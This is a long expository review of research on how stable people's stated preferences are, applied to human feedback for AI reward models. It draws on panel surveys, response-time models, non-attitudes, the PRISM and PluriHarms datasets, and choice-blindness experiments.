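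A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), used all three answers instead of just trying to predict the last one. Its method is based on which answer differs from the other two. If people vary around a fixed baseline, the different answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. If changes last, it comes first or last more often, as in ABB or AAB, and less often in the middle, as in ABA.

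The follow-up analyzed the same 183 questions separately for each group of respondents, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The settled model fitted better in all three groups for 69 questions. The updating model did so for only three: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home or went to bars. For 58 questions, the better-fitting model differed between groups, so data from one group can be a poor guide to whether views on a question are settled.

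### Which answers changed for good

In the 2020 study, some of the questions with the clearest updating concerned behavior that other people or physical objects help to maintain. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Changes in party membership lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were.

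In other cases, the thing people were judging had changed. For confidence in the executive branch, $\varphi$ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of Obama's arrival in office, but only 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely during his presidency. Similarly, if developers release a new version of an AI assistant between two rounds of questions, a user may rate "the assistant" differently without any change in what they want from it. Showing the same stored replies in each round would avoid this problem.

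Public debate seems to matter too. People updated their views on all six questions about gay rights during a period when many political leaders changed their positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but individuals updated their views on it much less, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the rise to younger generations replacing older ones. Age made a clear difference for 22 questions. Younger people updated more on 14 of them, and older people updated more on the other eight, including whether aging parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think much about some of these issues until later in life.

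### Longer studies and the size of change

Four years may be too short to see much lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), Lersch studied 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits in six surveys from five countries, some of which followed people for decades. Besides a fixed baseline (the settled model) and step-by-step updating (the active updating model), Lersch tested a model in which each person's answers follow their own straight line over time. The straight-line model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled model for 112, and the active updating model for none. This evidence suggests that people do change persistently as they go through life, but the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

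These results conflict less than they appear to. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that researchers should have asked how much people change rather than whether they do, because a study with enough people and enough time will detect some lasting change on almost anything. In Lersch's data, the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

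Edelmann and colleagues measured how much people's answers changed over time on 609 questions from seven surveys. They divided the variation in answers into stable differences between people, steady change within each person, and fluctuation, which includes both answering noise and real but temporary shifts. Stable differences typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation, fluctuation for 22% to 37%, and steady change for 3% to 8%. When they excluded fluctuation, steady change made up a median of 9.4% of the remaining variation, and never more than 26%.

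This measure shows differences that a yes-or-no test misses. Kiley and Vaisey had found updating in people's confidence in both the press and religious leaders. By the new measure, steady change accounted for 16% of the lasting variation in confidence in the press, but only 5% for religious leaders. However, because the measure assumes that change follows a straight line, if someone changes their mind and changes it back two years later, most of that movement counts as fluctuation, even if both views were sincere.

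### What feedback data would need

Vaisey and Kiley conclude that when someone changes a survey answer, researchers should assume by default that the change won't last. This is a sensible starting point for AI feedback too, so a single reversed choice should not replace everything a user said before. But the surveys mostly cover familiar social and political questions, asked years apart. Preferences about a new kind of AI tool may be less settled, so developers would need to measure how often those preferences change.

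Telling answering noise from lasting change takes at least three rounds of each repeated comparison, and more if the developers also want to test the assumptions or identify people with no view. The rounds should be far enough apart to limit recall, but not so far apart that preferences change several times in between. Equal gaps make the analysis simpler. Taking part in one round can also change people's later answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of this for at least some questions. A comparison group that first sees the questions in the last round would help reveal such an effect.

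The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. Suppose preferences behave as in the mixed row of the table, with 11% slips and 20% changes in each interval. If the comparisons are independent, an odd-one-out test would need about 370 of them, each answered three times, to have an 80% chance of detecting that changes last. Few users would answer more than 1,100 such questions.

Developers can therefore estimate stability for a region, which is a group of similar comparisons from one person or many. A region might contain all of Noor's choices between short and gentle messages, or many users' choices about the same topic. Larger regions provide more data but can hide differences within them. Kiley and Vaisey warn that a few people with large, lasting changes can raise $\varphi$ even if most people's answers only fluctuate, so an estimate for a group may not apply to any particular member.

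Within a region, developers should track the average answer as well as the correlations, because correlations don't show a shift that moves everyone in the same direction. In Hout and Hastings's data, the share of people with hardly any confidence in banks rose from 15% in 2006 to 42% in 2010. A uniform shift of this kind would not change Heise's stability estimate. Similarly, if Noor came to prefer gentler wording in all her messages at once, a correlation across her comparisons might not show the change.

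Noor's average would show a change with far fewer questions. Suppose she compares short and gentle versions of 20 messages, and picks the gentle version 6 times in the first round and 16 times in the second. The standard error of that difference is about 14 percentage points, so random slips are very unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points. A bad week could still explain it, because a mood can affect all 20 answers. If she picks the gentle version about 16 times again in a third round a month later, the change has probably lasted. If she is back to 6 or 7, it was temporary.

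## Estimating how firm a preference is from a single answer

Repeating questions takes time and tries people's patience, so developers who collect feedback for a reward model usually ask about each pair of replies only once. One choice shows which reply a person picked but not how firmly they prefer it. How long the person took, how strong they say their preference is, and how close the two replies' scores are under a fitted model can help fill that gap. Each cue helps estimate how near the person is to indifference, where they are least likely to give the same answer again.

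### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists link response time to preference strength with the **drift-diffusion model**. In this model, a person comparing replies A and B keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total moves toward the reply they prefer at an average rate $v$, but random fluctuations push it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches the upper boundary $a$ first, and B if it reaches the lower boundary $-a$ first. The rate $v$ represents the difference in how much the person likes the two replies, and $a$ represents their caution, because a higher boundary requires more evidence.

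*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting chance of choosing A:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of $2av$. The gap a reward model estimates therefore combines a person's preference with their caution, and we can't separate the two from choices alone.

To see what time adds, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. When the person decides, the total is at either $a$ or $-a$, so its average at that moment is $a$ times the average choice. The random fluctuations cancel out on average, so the same quantity also equals $v$ times the average decision time. Setting the two equal gives:

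$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Suppose Noor's boundary is 2, with time in seconds. The table shows what the model predicts for four pairs of replies.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing A | Average choice | Average time | Average choice ÷ average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 4.0 s | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 3.7 s | 0.125 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 2.4 s | 0.375 |
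| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 1.3 s | 0.75 |

If Noor judged each pair ten times, she would probably choose A every time at gaps of both 3 and 6, but she would answer almost twice as fast at the larger gap. Between gaps of 0 and 1, her choices would differ noticeably while her response times would hardly change. In line with this, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* found that response times add the most information when preferences are strong and little when they are weak.

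One answer is much weaker evidence than an average. In this example, an eight-second answer is about four times as likely if Noor is indifferent as if her gap is 3 in either direction. A one-second answer is only 1.8 times as likely at a gap of 3 as at indifference, and that ratio never exceeds 2.4, however fast she answers. People can answer fast at any preference strength because the total sometimes reaches a boundary quickly by chance, but they rarely answer very slowly unless they are close to indifferent.

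### Slow answers and later reversals

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found this pattern in experiments on money and also tested whether the time someone took on a first answer predicted a reversal on the second. In one experiment, 39 people went through the same 138 choices twice, each between a sure amount and a gamble. First choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. In another, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and the medians were 1.36 seconds for reversed choices and 1.17 seconds for repeated ones. Time predicted reversals in both experiments even after they accounted for how close in value the two options were, as estimated by a model fitted to each person's choices.

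They also tried ranking people by loss aversion from one decision. They offered 61 people the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 declined it. Those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses across all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, slower people tended to be more averse to losses, but that group was too small for a clear result.

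Boerstler and colleagues found similar evidence about moral judgments in their kidney study. They called an answer unstable if it differed from the person's more common choice for that pair. On each of the three controversial pairs in Study Two, the median time was 8 seconds for unstable answers and 6 seconds for stable ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. Across all six repeated pairs, 93.1% of answers were stable, compared with 92.1% of those that took at least 9 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance.

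A two-second difference between medians is weak evidence about any one answer, because response times varied widely. On two of the controversial pairs, the middle half of all times spanned 7 seconds. Given that spread, perhaps 35% of stable answers took more than 8 seconds. About 13% of answers to the controversial pairs were unstable, so if the 35% estimate is right, about 18% of answers slower than 8 seconds would be unstable. Developers could use slowness to choose which questions to repeat, but most slow answers would still match the person's usual choice.

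### Closeness in the fitted model and stated strength

Closeness was more clearly related to stability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, with a weight for each fact about a patient, and used it to score both patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap between the scores (rank correlation 0.54). The relationship held in an analysis that allowed for differences between participants.

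That correlation probably somewhat overstates how well the fitted weights predict stability. The team fitted the weights to all of a participant's answers, including the repeated ones, so evenly split answers on a pair pulled its fitted gap toward zero. The effect may be modest, since the controversial pairs made up only six of the 60 questions in a session. A fairer test would leave a pair out when fitting the weights that predict its stability.

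Once a model exists, measuring how close two options are requires no more data, but the model has to describe the individual. In a model fitted to many people's pooled answers, a small gap between the options may only reflect disagreement between people who each have a firm preference.

Developers can also ask people how strong their preference is. In the retest of personalized ChatGPT replies, people repeated their "much better" judgments more often than "slightly better" ones, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference. People may use these labels differently, so one person's "slightly better" can be as firm as another's "much better".

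### Training reward models with response times

Two papers from May 2026 add response times to preference learning. Both assume that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes. The ratio above holds only for averages, so we can't apply it to a single answer by dividing the choice by its response time. If Noor's gap is 3, dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging gives about 0.59 instead of the correct 0.375.

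Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, instead used the model to derive a weight for each choice from its response time. They proved that the weighted choices average out to the true rate $v$. With a boundary of 2, their formula counts a one-second choice of A as a gap of 6, a two-second choice as a gap of 2 and a four-second choice as a gap of 0.3. Any one estimate may be far off, but the errors cancel over many answers.

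The method can therefore estimate a group's average preference even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. Choices alone don't allow this when people differ, because a choice of A counts equally whether the person barely or strongly prefers it. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They compared its estimates with the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. With 5,000 anonymous answers, their method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only choices, leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times improved the estimate, but the Bradley-Terry model was already close on this simple task.

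The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the method estimates from the response times. If people differ in caution, this estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious person, and the preference estimates become biased. The method can correct for a reading time that is the same for every answer, but Echenique and colleagues leave varying reading times to future work.

Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) wanted a model to predict a new person's choices from a few examples without retraining. They proved that a simplified one-layer model can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. In their theory, adding response times removes this obstacle. The theory uses the ratio of average choice to average response time, with both averages taken over many annotators who share the same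 preferences.

Response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people unlike those in its training data, but lowered it slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%, on simulated people similar to them. The model was also tested on real choices by 42 people, who chose between pairs of foods and would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. Given 16 examples from people left out of training, the model correctly predicted 70.5% of choices with response times and 63.1% without. With only four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. The model also had each participant's ratings of the foods, which developers wouldn't normally have for chatbot replies.

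Neither paper tested judgments of AI replies, and Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets of these judgments don't record response times. One dataset that does, MultiPref, contains four judgments of each pair of replies, drawn from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used it to train reward models that score two replies further apart when the annotator chose between them faster. They compared times only within one annotator's work and among texts of similar length, since some people are slower and longer texts take more time.

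Kaufmann and colleagues' method had worked in simulations, where it matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, response time was not a useful signal of strength. They suggest that the form may explain this, because the recorded time also included rating the strength of each preference, judging several qualities separately and justifying the answers. Using stated strength instead of response time improved accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, but that requires several people's answers and doesn't show whether any one of them is unsure.

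Better statistical methods may help with part of the problem. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a way to train neural reward models so that small errors in estimating response times don't bias the learned scores. *Time Will Tell* (2018) gives a condition on response times under which choices reveal which option someone prefers, whatever form the noise in their answers takes. Both still require response times that mostly reflect the decision itself.

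### Other reasons for a slow answer

Reading time is the most obvious problem with chatbot replies. At 240 words a minute, two replies of 200 words take about 100 seconds to read. A 5% change in reading speed shifts that by 5 seconds, which is more than the range of decision times in Noor's table. Even a constant delay distorts the results if developers don't subtract it. Adding 3 seconds to every time in the table makes a preference that is six times as strong as another look only about three times as strong.

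Differences in caution can reverse the usual interpretation of response times. Suppose Noor and a more careful user both prefer A with a rate $v$ of 0.25, but Noor's boundary is 2 and the other user's is 3. Noor takes 3.7 seconds on average and chooses A 73% of the time. The careful user takes 7.6 seconds on average and chooses A 82% of the time. Because the slower person's answers are more repeatable here, it is safer to compare a person's response times with each other than with someone else's.

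When a method judges firmness by how quickly someone answers, distraction makes a firm preference look weak, as when someone takes a phone call halfway through. Practice has the opposite effect, because people speed up during a session and their later answers look firmer. Random tapping is worse, because if Noor taps a reply after one second just to clear the screen, the method will treat the tap as a strong preference.

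A long pause may also mean that someone thought carefully and reached a well-founded view. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same slow answer. They also caution that their results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, because most of the decisions they studied took one to three seconds.

### Strength now and change later

All these cues estimate how strong a preference is when the person answers, not whether it will last. In the earlier example of drift, Noor's gap was 2 in the first two months and −2 in the next two. The drift-diffusion model predicts an average time of 3.0 seconds in all four months, because time depends on the size of the gap and not its direction. She might also have called all four choices clear, and a model fitted to her early answers would have given the two replies very different scores. The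 developers couldn't have told from her second answer that she was about to change her mind.

Response times are more useful when there is a second answer. Noor might pick A and later pick B, taking about a second each time. Responses that fast are roughly three times as likely if she had a gap of 3 on both occasions as if she was indifferent on both. A quick reversal is therefore mild evidence that her preference really changed, provided she wasn't tapping at random.

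The cues also can't separate a weak preference that is settled from one that is still forming. When Noor was working out how to refuse a friend, her gap at the first rating was 0.5. The model predicts an average of 3.9 seconds for that gap and 4.0 seconds for a settled, indifferent person.

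## Answers given without a settled preference

Response times, stated strength and fitted scores can suggest how firm a preference is, but only if the person has one. Most people will answer a question even when they have no view on it, and some form a view only because they were asked. Political scientists and psychologists were studying both behaviors decades before reward models existed.

### Non-attitudes

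Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) made the case for non-attitudes, answers people give without having a settled opinion. The same American voters had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 10. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 about as well as they predicted answers from 1958, so people didn't seem to be gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random.

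People may answer without a settled preference to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results can change greatly when researchers add an "I don't know" option.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, interpreted the same kind of evidence differently in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that most voters did have stable views but vague questions measured them badly. Once he corrected for this error, the views looked highly stable. Well-informed voters had nearly as much trouble with the questions as everyone else, which suggested the questions were at fault.

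If 65% of people give the same answer in two interviews, that fits both Converse's account, in which some people have no settled view, and the alternative, in which everyone has a fixed view but sometimes misreports it. If 30% of people always give the same answer and the other 70% pick one of two answers at random, 65% will match (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). The same share will match if everyone has a fixed view and misreports it in 23% of interviews. A third interview doesn't distinguish the accounts, because under either one 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. After ten interviews, though, 30% of people would be perfectly consistent if Converse was right, and only 8% if everyone had a view and misreported it equally often.

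In the kidney study, which did repeat its questions that often, the controversial pairs revealed both kinds of people, so neither simple account seems to fit everyone. The difference matters a great deal for a reward model, because nothing can recover a view that doesn't exist, while clearer questions and more answers would recover the views that Achen described.

### Constructed preferences

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence that people build preferences while answering. In the classic demonstration, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a good chance of a small prize, and the other had a small chance of a large prize. Later they put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they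 had chosen the safer one. One common explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning.

These answers aren't random, because the reversals mostly go in one direction and someone asked the same kind of question again might well repeat their answer. If one developer asks Noor to choose between two replies and another asks her to score each separately, they could learn opposite preferences from her, and each could find her answers consistent.

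Constructed preferences can also vary from day to day. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and base their answers on whichever ones are on their mind. Noor may think about honesty one day and about her friend's feelings the next.

### Four types of response and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers people give in AI feedback into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, as when someone misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the reply. A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes, although it may be weakly formed.

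They propose four tests, all based on asking for the same judgment under different conditions.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question at another time | A non-attitude |
| Rewording | Asks for the same thing in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Presents the same replies in the opposite order | An artifact, such as always picking the first reply |
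| Consistency across items | Asks several questions about the same value | A non-attitude, or a genuine view that is still unsettled |

A settled preference should pass all four tests. Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores out of 100 as consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other. The rewording test works only if the meaning stays the same. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not a valid pair, because the second adds a criterion.

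The tests can misclassify indifferent people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators who repeat their own choices only about half the time are probably producing non-attitudes. In their formal model, a person prefers one reply, prefers the other, or has no genuine preference. Someone who has thought about both replies and likes them equally would also match her earlier choices about half the time, and the test would count her as having no view.

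They also recommend that each annotator see at least 15 to 20 repeated items. With 20 repeats, someone whose true agreement rate is 70% could easily score between 50% and 90%. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to spot the most erratic annotators but not to rank the rest.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Few feedback datasets include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM. To build this dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom talked with language models and rated the models' replies. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number.

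Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person rated. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Of these pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, some of the difference in scores may reflect real differences between the replies.

They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The 56% fits a much larger count in their appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) are inconsistent. The dataset contains 42,306 pairs of different models' replies to the same opening message, so the larger count may consist mostly of those pairs, which people have good reason to score differently.

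Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still unsettled. In a case they called a non-attitude, one person scored the same friendly response to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the researchers called a constructed preference because a reader could fairly see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

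The team selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, and 25 of them (57%) are non-attitudes. We can't work out how common non-attitudes are across all ratings without also knowing how many identical repeats people scored consistently.

Kirk and colleagues had examined identical replies without selecting for inconsistency. They also found 44 cases, though not the same ones. The same person's scores for identical replies differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different people scored the same reply to the same prompt, their scores differed by an average of 35 points. However, most of the identical replies came from related models answering the same message, so participants could usually compare them directly. The small differences therefore show how precisely people use the slider, and are weak evidence of whether their views last.

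Some of the 44 inconsistent cases may also come from a single sitting. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but several of their examples seem to come from the middle of a conversation. In one, a participant gives thanks for investment advice, and the reply got scores of 100 and 50. If both copies were on the screen together, the difference in scores can't be due to time. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some people may have rated one copy and left the other slider in the middle.

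A further weakness of the classification is that the researchers assigned the types by judging the content, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 greetings and similar exchanges, seven of the eight factual ones, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or tasks. That pattern largely follows from how they made these judgments, so it isn't independent evidence that the types are real. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

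### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. Across those three, 47 of 281 pairs of ratings (16.7%) were more than 30 points apart.

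| Request | People | Average harm ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but the prompts in these pairs may not be fully equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly, and the other asks how to maximize power output. Ratings of the second were 15 points lower on average, perhaps because the wording swayed people or because they saw a real difference in purpose. In the app pair, one prompt specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to represent harm judgments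 in general.

The analysis also doesn't measure how much people's ratings vary when the wording stays the same. Perhaps a person's two ratings would differ by more than 30 points just as often if the prompt were identical both times, in which case the rewording wouldn't be responsible. Researchers could check this by giving some participants the same prompt twice and others a reworded version the second time, then comparing how much the ratings change in each group.

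In the other four pairs, the team expected one prompt to seem more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), a rater scored the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that these are non-attitudes, but some could be deliberate judgments. For example, the team expected a question about self-injury to seem less harmful if the writer claimed to want to avoid the risks. A rater could reasonably see that claim as a pretext.

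### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority verdict on a prompt, using a different definition of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

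The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The team then simulated a typical small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and counting the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure appears to combine two separate results. Compared with using all raters, using only consistent raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. Together these make 28, or just under 19%. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only 17 labels, or 11.3%.

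Low variation within a theme doesn't show that a preference is stable, either. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates everything about children as very harmful will get a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will get a higher ratio. Both might give the same ratings a month later. The ratio may therefore partly measure whether people judge by topic or by the details of each request.

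Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove a viewpoint. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so the raters dropped would mostly be permissive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable answers bias the results toward permissiveness, but the same correlation would appear if permissive people paid more attention to differences within a theme.

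Filtering out inconsistent raters could remove many of the people who judge harm more leniently yet barely change the mix of ages, genders and political views, so checking the demographics of the remaining raters might not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits hardly predicted inconsistency. They leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

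### Richer noise models and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistics would not make the four types unnecessary. They accept that a reward model could estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each item to account for inconsistency, but say the types need different remedies because constructed preferences contain some information about values and non-attitudes contain none. They add that the inconsistency they found leans toward permissive judgments, which standard noise models handle badly.

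Their point about remedies is persuasive, although a hidden-state model can also treat people who answer at random as a separate type. The argument about permissiveness is weaker, because it relies on the within-theme ratio.

Another objection is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer clear cases reliably, and that it depends on the content and wording. The kidney study supports them, since careful participants often reversed their choices on hard pairs but almost never on easy ones. In PRISM, however, a slider left in the middle would more simply explain some of the most dramatic examples.

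### Choice blindness

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people don't notice that someone else has changed their answer. In the original experiment, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

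In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single reply, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

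In 42 of the 200 cases, the participant's written reason fitted the swapped reply. In 69 cases (34.5%), it still fitted the reply they had originally chosen, even though they hadn't objected to the one on the screen. Another 71 reasons were too vague to match to either reply. Nine participants described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any of their four swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in their written reason, so anyone who noticed but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

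The experiment is a good reason to distrust explanations that people write after choosing. At least some participants could defend a reply they had just rejected, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of a firm preference. But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the preference was unstable. Someone can reliably prefer clear answers and still not remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, especially when the page labels one as their choice. Swaps would be easier to miss in close pairs, and participants matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close.

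To test stability, an experimenter would have to ask people to choose between the same replies again, which Wu leaves to future work. The test would need to compare swapped pairs with unswapped ones, because the swap itself can alter a preference. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, manipulated choices between faces carried over into people's later choices, and reversed answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

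Ordinary annotation software stores the reply that the person picked, so it doesn't introduce the undetected swaps that Wu argues corrupt training data. Wu's related experiment with flipped labels is more informative about answers given without a preference. Wu trained reward models after flipping a share of the labels, so that the rejected reply counted as the chosen one. Flipping 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies in a small model, and flipping 33% halved it in a larger one. Someone who answers at random picks the "wrong" reply only half the time, so these levels correspond to data with about 33% and 65% random answers.

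Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy in predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points, so accuracy hardly reflected the damage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is expected because scattered random picks shrink the gap between two replies' scores well before they change which reply scores higher.

Flips concentrated on close pairs did more harm than random flips. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when Wu flipped the same number at random. Non-attitudes would probably do less damage, because random answers would flip only about half of the close pairs, while Wu flipped all of them.

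## How preferences form through experience and through AI systems

People who answer inconsistently because they are still working out what they like should become more consistent as they gain experience, while people who are careless or indifferent have no particular reason to. Developers can use this difference to recognize a forming preference, but they need several rounds of answers and must know what the person experienced between rounds. An AI assistant often determines those experiences, so it can affect the preference it is supposed to learn.

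### Inconsistency that shrinks

Suppose people answer the same comparisons in four rounds. The table shows how often answers from two rounds would match if inconsistency came from noise, drift or a preference that is settling. As before, half of the preferences favor each reply, and preferences change equally often in both directions.

| What happens | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Rounds 3 and 4 | Rounds 2 and 4 | Rounds 1 and 4 |
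|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: 20% of answers are slips | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Drift: 32% of preferences change in each interval | 68% | 68% | 68% | 56% | 52% |
| Forming: 32% change, then 16%, then 8% | 68% | 84% | 92% | 79% | 60% |

Agreement between successive rounds stays flat when answers are noisy or preferences drift steadily, and rises only when preferences are settling. Comparing each round with the final round, round 4, is less informative because agreement then rises under drift too, from 52% to 56% to 68%. This happens because recent answers resemble the final ones more than old answers do.

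Agreement may also rise because people remember their earlier answers or make fewer slips as they get used to the task. A preference between two options can settle near indifference, and the person's answers to that pair will then keep varying. Looking at many comparisons together is therefore safer than looking at a single pair.

### Experiments with new products

In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied preferences between unpleasant noises, which people were unlikely to have already. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that listeners earned for sitting through it, and the points determined most of their pay. Each of the 84 students began with 20 practice trials of one of four kinds. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one noise was as loud and as long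 as the other but earned fewer points. The fourth group made hard choices that involved trade-offs.

Everyone then chose one noise from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new noises, hearing the chosen one each time, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever someone chose a noise they later rated below the alternative. Among students who had heard the practice noises without choosing, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had practiced on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely think these students had already settled their preferences during practice. However, the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the hard-choice and easy-choice groups, so the evidence that hard choices are better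 practice is weak.

Students who had practiced on easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practiced on hard ones, but their choices were no more consistent. The easy practice seems to have convinced them that the task was simple. Developers who used stated strength to decide which preferences were settled would have mistakenly trusted this group more.

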